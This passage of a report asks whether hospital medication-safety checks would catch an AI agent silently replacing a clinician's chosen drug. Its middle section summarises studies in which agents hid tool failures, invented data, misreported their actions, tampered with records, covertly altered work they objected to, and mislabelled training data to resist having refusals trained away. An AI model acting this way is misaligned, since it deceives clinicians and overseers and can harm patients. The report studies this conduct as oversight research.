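# Hospital medication safety checks as a test of oversight for clinical AI agents

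## How a hospital medication order travels, and what a silent substitution is

A medication order is the recorded instruction to give a patient a drug at a stated dose, route and frequency. In a large hospital, a clinician enters it into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores the patient's notes, orders, test results and medication list. Several people and programs check the order before the patient receives the drug. Hospitals built these checks to catch human mistakes, such as misreading a drug name or giving a patient someone else's tablet.

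Clinical AI agents are starting to do part of this work. These are language-model systems that read a patient's record and act in it, for example by drafting orders or notes. If an agent replaced the treatment a clinician chose with a different one and told nobody, would any of the existing checks reveal the change?

Whether a check catches a silent substitution depends mostly on what information it compares the order or drug with, and on who wrote that information. This information is the check's reference, such as the list of the patient's diagnoses or of the medicines the patient takes at home. A check can find a swap only if the new drug conflicts with the reference. If the agent also wrote the reference, there may be no conflict.

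### From decision to dose

Suppose a 72-year-old patient comes into hospital with a skin infection. At home the patient takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting), for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can let clots form and cause strokes. The admitting clinician decides to continue the apixaban.

*Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) describes the route such an order takes in larger US hospitals and at Helsinki University Hospital in Finland. It starts with the home medication list, which staff build from two sources. US hospitals also pull in records from retail pharmacies. Medication reconciliation means comparing the patient's medication lists at admission, transfer and discharge and resolving the differences. At admission, staff use the home list as the reference, and it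 shows apixaban.

The clinician then enters the order by picking apixaban from a structured form that offers the common doses and frequencies. An agent can enter the same order by sending a message to the record's server. In the test environment of *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), agents read the record through one type of web request and propose orders through another. Messages ordering two different drugs for the same condition differ in only a few fields.

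When an order is entered, decision support software applies rules that warn about doses, allergies, interactions or missing indications (an indication is the condition for which the patient needs the drug). The rules check the order against the patient's record, including age, kidney function, allergies and other active medicines, and against stored facts about each drug. Neither source shows which drug the clinician meant to order.

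A pharmacist then reviews the order before the drug leaves the pharmacy or the ward's dispensing cabinet. The pharmacist checks the dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines, relying again on the record and also on their own training. The extent of this review varies between hospitals. US inspectors expect it for nearly every order, with exceptions for emergencies and for drugs given with a physician present. In Helsinki, when Shermock and colleagues wrote, pharmacists reviewed only certain orders on some wards, mostly after the fact, and nurses could give a drug before anyone had verified the order.

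An automated cabinet on the ward keeps routine drugs locked until the pharmacist has verified the order, and then a nurse can take out the tablet. Nurses can override the lock for urgent drugs such as antidotes.

In barcode medication administration, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug at the bedside to confirm that both match the active order. Because the scan checks against the order, it detects the wrong tablet or the wrong patient but cannot detect a wrong order. Shermock and colleagues call pharmacist verification crucial because the scan after it "relies on correct orders". The scan also records the dose in the administration record. Hospitals call the process a closed loop when the order, dispensed product and given dose all match one another electronically.

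At discharge, staff reconcile the lists again and the patient goes home with a new one.

### Decision, order and notes

In paper systems, a medication order went through a separate "transcribing" step, in which a clerk had to read the prescription and interpret it correctly. *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US government patient-safety site PSNet, still lists this step. Electronic order entry largely removed it, because the clinician's own selection became the order. An agent that turns a clinician's decision into an order brings the step back, and unlike the clerk, the agent may also write the notes.

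The order and the notes should both match what the clinician decided. A silent substitution happens when an agent replaces the treatment the clinician chose with another and does not disclose the change, whatever the cause. The agent may have misread a list, followed a pattern from its training, or acted on an instruction that an outsider planted in a document. Whoever has to fix the agent needs to know the cause, but it does not affect how a barcode scanner works.

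The order and the notes are sure to be in the record, but the decision may exist only in the clinician's memory or in a remark made on a ward round. If the agent orders rivaroxaban, another anticoagulant, in place of the apixaban, the swap can take several forms.

| Variant | Clinician decided | Order | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order changes | Apixaban | Rivaroxaban | Continue apixaban |
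| Order and notes change to agree | Apixaban | Rivaroxaban | Continue rivaroxaban |
| Invented reason | Apixaban | Rivaroxaban | Changed to rivaroxaban; patient prefers one tablet a day |
| Altered after signing | Apixaban | Apixaban at signing, rivaroxaban afterwards | Continue apixaban |
| Reported but never taken | Apixaban | None | Apixaban ordered |

If the agent changes only the order, the order no longer matches the note, and anyone who compares them can see the discrepancy. If the agent also rewrites the note, the only remaining mismatches are with the clinician's memory and, at admission, with the home medication list, provided the agent did not compile that list too.

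A substitution is even harder to catch when the note gives an invented reason for it. A pharmacist who notices that the patient used to take apixaban will find a believable explanation, since patients with atrial fibrillation do take rivaroxaban once a day and apixaban twice. The note discloses a change, but the substitution still counts as silent because the note attributes the decision to a clinician who never made it.

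Altering an order after the clinician signs it bypasses the clinician's own review, because there was no discrepancy to catch at signing. Whether anyone looks at the order again depends on which checks the hospital runs on modified orders.

An agent may also report an action it never took. This stretches the word "substitution", since the replacement is no treatment at all, but it belongs here because the clinician's choice doesn't reach the patient and the record hides that. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health agents that talk to patients, some agents claimed clinical actions without making the matching tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts on other software. This shows that agents can behave this way, but little about how common the behaviour would be on a ward, because those agents were not placing hospital orders. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance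 of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports a related but more ordinary problem. Failures to produce structured actions for the patient's chart were the most common theme in clinicians' feedback (42 entries, 39.3%). These failures were visible to the clinicians who reported them.

A missing order is also hard to catch, because the pharmacist has nothing to verify and the nurse has nothing to scan. Reconciliation is the check that can catch it, because the home medication list shows a drug that the active orders lack.

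### Apixaban and rivaroxaban

The rivaroxaban order is a demanding test because it looks like good practice. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, recommends 5 mg twice daily for patients with atrial fibrillation. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for those with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. If the 72-year-old patient weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, none of the three applies and 5 mg twice daily is correct.

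Rivaroxaban dosing depends on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for rivaroxaban, revised in March 2026, gives 20 mg once daily with the evening meal when clearance is above 50 mL/min, and 15 mg when it is 50 or below. The usual formula for clearance is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women. This patient's clearance is about 76 mL/min if male and 64 if female. Both are above 50, so the valid dose is 20 mg, which the agent orders.

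Clinicians use both regimens every day. The American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026) summarises a South Korean trial of 1,803 patients with atrial fibrillation in which the treatment group received one drug or the other at exactly these doses. Hospitals also stock both drugs. *Direct Oral Anticoagulant Guideline* (Tanprayoon, 2026), the policy of University Hospital at Downstate in New York, includes dosing tables for each and directs clinicians switching a patient from apixaban to start the new drug when the next apixaban dose would have been due. A patient who took apixaban in the morning would therefore start rivaroxaban that evening, which is when it is normally given. Under the same policy, pharmacists check laboratory values for contraindications before they verify an order, and this patient's values show none.

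The swap might matter, because apixaban caused less bleeding than rivaroxaban in a trial that Castellucci, Chen and Kovacs (2026) report in *Bleeding Risk with Apixaban vs. Rivaroxaban in Acute Venous Thromboembolism*. Clinically relevant bleeding occurred in 3.3% of the apixaban group and 7.1% of the rivaroxaban group over three months, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Apixaban outperforms rivaroxaban in venous thromboembolism bleeding risk*. Those patients had new clots in the legs or lungs, for which rivaroxaban treatment starts at 15 mg twice daily for three weeks, so the figures do not apply directly to atrial fibrillation. Whether the two drugs differ in atrial fibrillation is still an open question. A MedPath registry entry describes a planned US Veterans Affairs trial comparing them in about 10,000 patients, and its summary says that "no one knows for sure."

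The reasons can also be specific to the patient. Tanprayoon advises against combining rivaroxaban with amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, but places no such restriction on apixaban. If this patient took amiodarone, an interaction warning might expose the swap by accident. In this example, the patient does not take it.

The clinician made a real choice, and the agent overrode it with a defensible alternative. This makes the case useful for testing, because it distinguishes checking whether an order is reasonable from checking whether it matches the clinician's choice. A check that does only the first will pass rivaroxaban, which is correct by that standard.

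### Hydralazine for hydroxyzine

In a contrasting case, the checks have more evidence of an error. A clinician chooses hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for a patient with severe itching, but the agent orders hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. The names look and sound alike, and people confused such drugs long before software did. PSNet describes them as having similar names and appearance but completely different pharmaceutical properties.

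Here the new drug does not fit the patient's condition. If the problem list shows itching and no high blood pressure, software or a pharmacist checking for an indication will find none for hydralazine. The same check would not catch the switch to rivaroxaban, because atrial fibrillation is an indication for both anticoagulants. It would also miss the switch to hydralazine if the patient had high blood pressure, which is common among hospital patients.

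### Swaps that hospitals permit

Hospitals also replace drugs on purpose, often without phoning the prescriber. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) defines therapeutic interchange as the authorised exchange of therapeutic alternatives under written guidelines or policies approved in advance. The two drugs differ chemically, but the committee that manages the hospital's drug list expects them to have similar effects and safety at equivalent doses. The St. Joseph's Health policy *Therapeutic Substitution* (2023) lets pharmacists make approved swaps when they verify an order, "without further approval from the prescriber".

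Prescribers are not always told about a therapeutic interchange, so notification alone does not distinguish it from silent substitution. Gray, Bertch and colleagues (2005), in *Guidelines for Therapeutic Interchange*, accept that pharmacists need not notify the prescriber of each swap if the hospital's policy does not require it. Practice varies. A work group behind the Virginia Board of Pharmacy's *Report on Pharmacist Initiation of Therapeutic Interchange* (2025) wanted any new state law to require pharmacists to tell the prescriber, and thought 24 hours a reasonable limit.

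Other differences are firmer. Prescribers know of the policy beforehand and can opt out of it for a given patient. A committee decides in advance which exchanges are allowed, and Gray and colleagues warn against policies that would let a pharmacist pick any alternative from a whole class of drugs. They also want patients to understand that one drug has replaced another, since a patient who misses this may take both. That would be dangerous with two anticoagulants, for example if a patient sent home with rivaroxaban also kept taking the apixaban they already had.

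Anticoagulants can also be switched under an open programme. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Direct Oral Anticoagulant (DOAC) switching programme* moves some patients with atrial fibrillation from edoxaban to apixaban after a structured review of their kidney function, weight and current medicines. An agent that applied an approved list of exchanges and recorded each one would be doing therapeutic interchange, but the agent in the apixaban case has no such list.

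Permitted swaps probably make silent ones harder to spot. The Virginia Board of Pharmacy reports that a health system's EHR often drives the permitted swap when a drug is prescribed, before a pharmacist sees the order. Staff in such a hospital are used to seeing inpatients on a different drug from the one they take at home, so they could mistake a silent swap for a permitted one.

### Why hospitals make a useful test

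Few of the workplaces that AI agents are entering probably have this many checks on a single action. According to Shermock and colleagues, US hospitals adopted single-dose packaging in the 1970s, dispensing cabinets in the 1980s, and barcode scanning and electronic order entry in the 1990s, and a 2009 federal law then paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records.

In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, Poon, Keohane and Yoon (2010) tested a closed loop of electronic ordering, barcodes and an electronic administration record in an academic medical centre, and found significantly fewer administration errors. *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, a 2021 overview, gives baseline rates to compare with an agent's performance: errors occur in about 7% of prescriptions and 19.1% of opportunities for error when staff give drugs.

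These numbers need careful reading because, as a National Academies report notes, published error rates depend on how intensively, and by what method, researchers look for errors. In Helsinki, recorded ordering errors rose after the new EHR arrived, partly because they had been under-reported in the old system. The rates also describe human error. A tired doctor who clicks on the wrong drug has usually written the right one in the note, where a colleague can find it.

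## What AI agents now do with orders, and whether they hide changes

In late 2026, AI tools in US hospitals and clinics draft medication orders, and clinicians sign them. Only the clinician knows for certain which treatment they chose. Signing gives them a chance to compare the draft with that choice, a chance they would lose if an agent placed orders alone.

### Drafting for a signature

Most of these tools are "ambient", meaning they listen to the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into notes and draft orders. Oracle Health, which sells EHR software, added order drafting to its ambient tool in February 2026. According to Oracle (2026), the drafts include laboratory tests, imaging, follow-up appointments, and new and refilled prescriptions, and physicians review and approve them.

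Physicians rarely say a whole order aloud. One might say "let's keep you on your blood thinner" and leave out the drug's name, dose and frequency. Oracle's software completes the draft using the patient's earlier orders, the physician's favourites and the organisation's preferences. For the patient who takes apixaban, earlier orders would probably lead the software to the right drug. But if the hospital has none on file and the physician's favourites include rivaroxaban, the software could draft an order for rivaroxaban even when working as designed.

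Epic, Oracle's larger rival, holds 43.7% of the acute-care EHR market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). On 4 February, Epic released Chart with Art, a charting tool that drafts notes and suggested orders during the visit, as *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026) reports. The tool prepares the note and other documentation for the clinician to review, and by August it was in use in more than 70 specialties.

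*What Epic is signaling for 2026*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes plans for Epic's tool to prepare orders with suggestions based on laboratory results, guidelines and insurers' approval requirements. The tool could therefore legitimately suggest a drug the clinician did not name. The clinician will know about the change if the screen marks the drug as a suggestion. Without that mark, the drug would appear to be one the clinician had named, and only a careful reading before signing would stop the silent substitution.

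Other companies build on top of these record systems. Abridge (2025) announced a pilot in which medications discussed in an outpatient visit appear in Epic afterwards, ready for the clinician to order. Products described as "autonomous" can also stop at a draft. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) describes agents that prepare a day's charts, audit referral letters and look for overdue tests, then present finished drafts for sign-off.

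Oracle and Abridge both launched order drafting for appointments, not for hospital wards. A prescription from a clinic usually goes to a community pharmacy, so no hospital pharmacist verifies it and no nurse scans the tablet at the bedside. On the wards, ambient tools mainly write notes. Abridge's inpatient product writes admission, progress and consultation notes, and 11 health systems use Epic's charting tool for bedside nursing. Hospital staff check orders against these notes, and agents may be writing the notes before they write many of the orders.

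### Acting without a signature

No hospital appears to have publicly reported an agent that places medication orders before a clinician approves them. The nearest case is outside hospitals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot that lets an agent renew prescriptions for consumers who ask. Inside hospitals, agents do related work, such as summarising charts for pharmacists who are verifying orders at Advocate Health (HLTH, 2026). An agent called MIRA orders tests and plans treatment by itself, but it works in a sealed-off test record with simulated evaluations, according to EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions*.

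A hospital could allow unsigned orders without announcing it, so the lack of public reports doesn't prove that none do. But *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States between August and December 2025, concluded that agents worked under near-total human oversight. The paper attributes this to safety, regulation and liability. Panellists in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) also agreed that human oversight remains essential, though they treated autonomy as something to increase gradually.

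The technical barriers are getting lower. Epic's Agent Factory lets health systems build agents that act across workflows without writing code. Early adopters have it now, and Epic plans wide availability in 2027. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) reports tests of agents that operate record systems and insurers' websites as a person would, for referrals and insurance approvals. Epic is also looking at agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). An agent that can fill in a referral on screen could probably fill in a drug order too, unless its permissions prevent it.

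Some organisations already review certain AI actions only afterwards. Healthmonix, a vendor, reports that four organisations, including UC San Diego Health, have moved beyond AI assistants that need approval for every suggestion. Karandeep Singh, UC San Diego's chief health AI officer, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who checks an action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who reviews what the AI has already done. If hospitals used the second arrangement for drug orders, a patient could take the rivaroxaban before the clinician saw the order.

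### How often agents make undisclosed changes

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI agents silently replace the drug a clinician chose, and standard tests are poorly suited to measuring it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* notes that only three of the 300 tasks in MedAgentBench, a test set for agents working in health records, require a medication order. In *CAREAgent* (2026), a model grades an agent's orders against a reference list and is told to accept "therapeutically equivalent medications". An order for rivaroxaban could therefore count as correct when the reference lists apixaban, so a high score does not show that the agent orders what the clinician asked for.

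The available evidence comes from related tasks. It suggests that an agent may change an order because it makes a mistake, covers for a failed tool, defers to a user, or disagrees with an instruction.

#### Slips

*Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested whether agents notice that a record belongs to the wrong patient. The researchers built a test record from real emergency department data and told agents to copy diagnosis codes from visit headers into patients' charts. Each batch held ten visits by the same patient. In some batches, the researchers had tampered with one visit by swapping in another patient's header, changing one digit of the record number or altering the age. Agents could enter "UNKNOWN" if unsure.

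Six models made 1.2 million tool calls and rarely used that option. GPT-4.1 flagged a completely swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never caught the subtler changes. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of swapped headers and under 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat identified no mismatches, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. These agents copied the information they were given and failed to notice the errors, but they hid nothing. The task was clerical and involved no drug orders, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Still, an agent that put an apixaban order in the wrong patient's chart by mistake would give no more warning than one that moved it there deliberately.

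Slips also occur in a product that clinicians use with real patients. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* describes Hyperscribe, an agent that turns visit audio into chart updates. In 8 of 107 feedback entries, clinicians reported that it had confused the speakers, and in one case it recorded the psychiatric history of a patient's father as the patient's own. The developers, who also wrote the study, changed the instructions and the speech software, and such reports fell. Clinicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the feedback cannot show how many they missed.

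#### Tool failures

Agents more clearly hide something when a tool breaks. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 simple tasks in which a tool or file did not work. They counted a run as deceptive if the agent's final report would pass as a success but its actual steps would not. This definition, like that of silent substitution, doesn't require intent to deceive.

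In one group of tasks, which resembles a drug swap, the agent had to answer a question from a particular file that it could not open, while the same folder held a readable file with a similar name and a plausible answer. An honest agent would report the problem. On average, the models used the other file without saying so in 53.6% of cases, ranging from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to 90% for GLM-4.5. In other tasks, agents that failed to download a document invented one and saved it under the name the user had asked for. One agent that could not find a dose for Xarelto (rivaroxaban) supplied a specific figure with a plausible explanation.

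Guo and colleagues ran two further experiments that bear on order entry. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers dropped that requirement for three of the models, the share of runs with an unreported failure fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. An order form also has a fixed format, with boxes for the drug and the dose but often no good place to write "I could not open the medication list". Telling agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the deception rates for the same three models still ranged from 25% to 50%.

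Those were 2025 models. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,532 tasks that each came in two versions. The neutral version contained only routine instructions. The other added an inducement to deceive, which could be pressure, an incentive, a conflict between goals, or an opportunity such as a system that trusts the agent's own review status. In tool-use tasks, the models misreported what had happened in 2.2% to 23.8% of neutral cases and 27.1% to 80.6% of cases with an inducement. Across all task types, the rate with inducements was 74.3% in medicine and life sciences, against 37.2% in software engineering, where automated tests can expose a false claim.

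More pressure sometimes led to less deception. When Xu and colleagues combined four inducements, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% because the model refused more often. A single incentive within an ordinary task was more dangerous, and is probably more realistic for a hospital, where someone might mention that the ward needs its discharge orders finished by noon.

Users describe similar behaviour outside laboratories. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user-reported failures and found 679 (10.3%) in which the agent misstated what it had done. One user learned that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had said it had. The 10.3% is a share of reported failures, so it does not measure how often this happens per task.

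#### Deference to a user

*ClinAuth* simulates a hospital in which an attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, proposes a treatment to a model that controls access to the electronic health record. The researchers varied the physician's tone and the model's incentives. Over 20,000 simulations, models let fatal errors through in 37.33% of the harmful cases and refused correct treatment in 17.08% of the control cases.

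Neither figure measures the rate of silent substitution, because a model that lets a bad order through keeps the physician's choice, and a refusal visibly stops the order. The study does show how much a model's handling of an order can depend on who is asking. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* found the same dependence in about 10 million outputs from 20 models. Of those outputs, 11.7% were harmful, and the rate was highest when prompts invoked authority or told the model that someone else would take responsibility. In cases based on real discharge recommendations, a short safety reminder cut the rate of harmful responses from 46.6% to 24.5%.

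When several people instruct one agent, it could substitute a drug by following instructions. Suppose a consultant decides on apixaban, and a junior doctor later asks the agent to put everything on a once-daily schedule. If the agent orders rivaroxaban to comply, it has followed its latest instruction but overridden the consultant. If it tells neither doctor that the drug has changed, the checks have the same problem as in the original example.

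A user can also ask an agent to alter the record. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's website, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) simulated a company founder whose requests would conceal a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in 20 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in none. A clinician who wanted to hide a mistake might make similar requests to an agent that can edit notes, though nobody has reported such a case.

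#### Disagreement with the instruction

Lynch and colleagues also placed models in a fictional AI laboratory, on a project the model had earlier objected to, and checked whether it did the work as approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1 of 20. The other ten models made no covert changes in a combined 200 runs.

Agents interfered openly much more often than covertly. Summed across all twelve models, they blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team in 88 of 240 runs, and hid their interference in 12. Open interference would be far less dangerous in a hospital, since a clinician who learns of the change can reverse it. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues examine most closely, Gemini left its change out of its report but admitted it when a colleague asked directly whether the work matched the approved plan.

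The authors warn against reading the counts as general rates. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it, mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low count for another model may only mean that they didn't find a version in which it would fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output also included a remark that it might be in a test. The sample is small too, at 20 runs per model. By a standard 95% interval, a model that made no covert changes in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16% in this scenario.

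Another experiment in the same report gives better evidence that disagreement causes the behaviour. Models had to label transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt stated the opposite consequence for the same transcripts, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. The researchers had picked transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the size of the effect may differ on other subjects.

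### Why a check has to work for all four causes

A pharmacist who opens the rivaroxaban order sees the same drug, dose and frequency, and the patient takes the same tablet, whether the agent misheard the clinician, could not open the home medication list, deferred to another doctor or judged apixaban the worse choice. Nothing in the order shows which of these happened, so a check that worked for only one of them would require someone to know the cause beforehand.

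The causes do leave different traces. After a slip in the order, the note may still list apixaban. An agent that covers for a failed tool may write a note to fit its guess. An agent that changes an order because it disagrees with it has a reason to make the whole record consistent. A check that relies on finding the right drug elsewhere in the chart will therefore work best against slips and worst against concealment.

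Developers can reduce each cause separately, with better models, clearer error messages, safety reminders or different training. The experiments above suggest that none of these remedies fully solves the problem. Low rates in testing can also rise when conditions change. In *DecepEval*, Grok 4.5's deception rate on long tasks was 3.1% under neutral conditions, the second lowest, and 99.6% with an inducement, the highest.

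A hospital also cannot rely on the agent's closing message to learn what the agent did. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tests agents that have a tool for retrieving a patient's identifying details, which their tasks do not require. The researchers put a marker in those details and count an access as silent if the agent used the tool but the marker is missing from its final answer. Such an access shows up only in the log of the agent's actions. Similarly, if an agent looked up apixaban, ordered something else and did not mention the switch, only the log would show it.

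### How far the results carry over to hospitals

These percentages cannot be used to estimate how many silent swaps would occur among a hospital's daily orders, because most come from scenarios that researchers built to produce failures. Deployed products also have narrower permissions than many test agents, and a clinician still signs the orders. The tests do show that agents can do these things, though some are more plausible on a ward than others.

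The tool-failure result probably transfers best to hospitals, because its triggers are ordinary events, such as a file that will not open, that are common in hospital systems. The tasks required no hostile user or moral dilemma, and more recent models still misreported some failures under neutral conditions. Heidi's agents are supposed to report what stopped them from finishing a task, which is the right behaviour. A hospital could test this by disconnecting the medication list and watching what the agent orders.

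The evidence on slips comes partly from real clinical work, but it concerns diagnosis codes and visit notes rather than medication orders. Studies have tested deference to users in clinical scenarios, mostly as a choice between safe and unsafe treatment. Those tests don't show whether an agent would swap one acceptable anticoagulant for another to please a user.

Disagreement is the part of those experiments that applies least well to medication orders. The models objected to work on AI systems or to surveillance, but an agent has little moral reason to object to a choice between apixaban and rivaroxaban. It might object to a large opioid dose for a dying patient, or to a drug that a guideline advises against. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an agent would quietly change such an order.

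Hospitals that monitor their own agents will find treatment choices hard to assess. The clinicians who evaluated Hyperscribe wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and they consistently named treatment planning, including medication changes, among the hardest things to write criteria for. One said the criteria tended to be generic, mostly for treatment plans. The rivaroxaban order would meet a generic criterion such as "continues appropriate anticoagulation".

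## Prescribing software and closed-loop checks

Prescribing software is usually the first check on an order, and its rules start running while someone is still entering the order. Most US hospitals buy these rules from an outside company as a medication knowledge base and connect it to their EHR. The knowledge base contains drug facts and the logic that turns them into warnings.

### What the rules read

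The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that rates hospitals on safety, tests these rules with invented patients. Its *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) list the data that staff must load before the rules can work: age, sex, weight, height, allergies, laboratory results and diagnoses. Different rules compare the order with different information.

| Rule | What it compares the order with | An order that should trigger it |
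|---|---|---|
| Dose | The drug's safe range for one dose or one day | Ten times the usual dose of digoxin |
| Route | The routes that are safe for the drug | Hydroxyzine into a vein |
| Allergy | The patient's recorded allergies | Penicillin for a patient allergic to it |
| Interaction | The patient's other medicines | Simvastatin with itraconazole, which can damage muscle |
| Duplicate | Other medicines of the same kind | Two statins |
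| Diagnosis | Conditions that make the drug dangerous | Propranolol for a patient with asthma |
| Age | Drugs to avoid in older people | Diazepam for a patient over 65 |
| Laboratory | Test results, including kidney function | Potassium for a patient whose potassium is high |
| Indication | Conditions that would justify the drug | Metformin for a patient with no recorded diabetes |

The diagnosis and indication rules read the same problem list. A diagnosis rule fires when the list includes a dangerous condition, and an indication rule fires when the list lacks a justifying one. None of the nine rules reads the clinician's decision.

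A prescriber's options depend on the type of warning. A hard stop blocks the order and cannot be overridden. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) reserves hard stops for a few cases, such as injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid. When the antibiotic Bactrim is ordered with the anticoagulant warfarin, it recommends an alert that the prescriber can override, because the patient may need both drugs and the doctor can monitor clotting. Weaker warnings are only coloured flags beside the order. Some warnings appear only when the prescriber signs the order. Some hospitals also set different warning levels for trainees and senior physicians.

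### Running the two swaps through the rules

The rivaroxaban order passes nearly all of these rules because its dose is valid for this patient, nothing in the record conflicts with it, and atrial fibrillation is a valid reason to prescribe it.

The duplicate rule comes closest to catching the swap, since it should fire if apixaban and rivaroxaban are both active. But an agent that orders rivaroxaban instead of apixaban leaves only one anticoagulant order, so there is no duplicate to detect.

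An age rule might also trigger a warning, depending on the hospital. The Leapfrog Group advises hospitals to base age rules on the best-supported entries in the Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that older adults should generally avoid. The entries it selects do not include rivaroxaban, but a hospital that loaded the whole list, which also covers anticoagulants, might see a warning for a 72-year-old. The same warning would appear if the clinician had chosen rivaroxaban, so it would not reveal a swap.

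If an agent orders a usual dose of hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine, the order can also pass the dose, allergy and interaction rules. Only an indication rule is likely to flag it, and only if the hospital has one that covers hydralazine and the patient has no recorded high blood pressure.

### How often the warnings appear

Hospitals differ widely in which rules they switch on, and the Leapfrog test measures this. Staff enter 9 to 13 invented patients into the hospital's own system. A clinician who normally prescribes there then enters a set of dangerous orders and records each warning. The score is the share of those orders that triggered the correct warning. The test also includes harmless orders to identify hospitals that report warnings for everything.

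*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Almost all the test orders came from real cases in which a patient was injured or killed. The hospitals had volunteered for the test, so the national average was probably lower.

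Scores have since risen to about 75% (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, 2026). The share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025 (Leapfrog Group, *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*, 2026). To meet the standard, a hospital must enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders through prescribing software and show warnings for at least 60% of the test's common, serious errors, so it can pass while missing four in ten of those errors (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026).

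Performance also differed widely between rules. In 2018, hospitals' software flagged 98.4% of the test orders that conflicted with an allergy but only 33.2% of those that conflicted with a diagnosis. To find out why, Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a widely used knowledge base, with every warning switched on. It scored 94%, while hospitals using it averaged 65.7% that year, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. Two of the study's five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span. Still, the gap is consistent with hospitals' known practice of switching off or narrowing warnings so that prescribers are not swamped by them.

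Hospitals did better than Medi-Span alone in one category, scoring 95.3% on unsafe routes against its 50%. Some of the test scenarios fell outside what the vendor had chosen to cover, and many hospitals leave the unsafe route off the order form, so no warning is needed.

Local settings matter far more than the brand of EHR, which explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. In 2024, the 16 hospitals in one healthcare system scored from 26% to 89%, although all used the same EHR and knowledge base. An agent could therefore make the same mistake at two hospitals in the same system and trigger a warning at only one.

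These warnings seem to prevent human errors. The Leapfrog Group cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which computerised ordering cut serious medication errors from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. In a 2013 study that Classen and colleagues cite, each 5% rise in a hospital's test score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions, though hospitals with high scores may also be more careful in other ways.

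The score has serious gaps as a guide to silent substitution. It records whether a warning appeared but not whether anyone acted on it. None of the test's eight categories covers missing indications, the rule that matters most for hydralazine. The test also excludes automatic substitutions. If the hospital's system replaces the test drug with another, staff must record the drug as impossible to order, and the order is left out of the score.

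### What indication alerts catch

In *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*, Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014) studied the missing rule using records from April 2006 to February 2012 at a University of Illinois hospital in Chicago and its clinics. When a prescriber ordered one of a selected set of drugs and the patient's problem list had no matching condition, an alert offered one or more possible diagnoses. The prescriber could choose a diagnosis for the software to add to the problem list, click OK to ignore the alert, or cancel the order.

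The researchers had no record of what each prescriber had meant to order, so they inferred it. They counted an intercepted error when all of these held:

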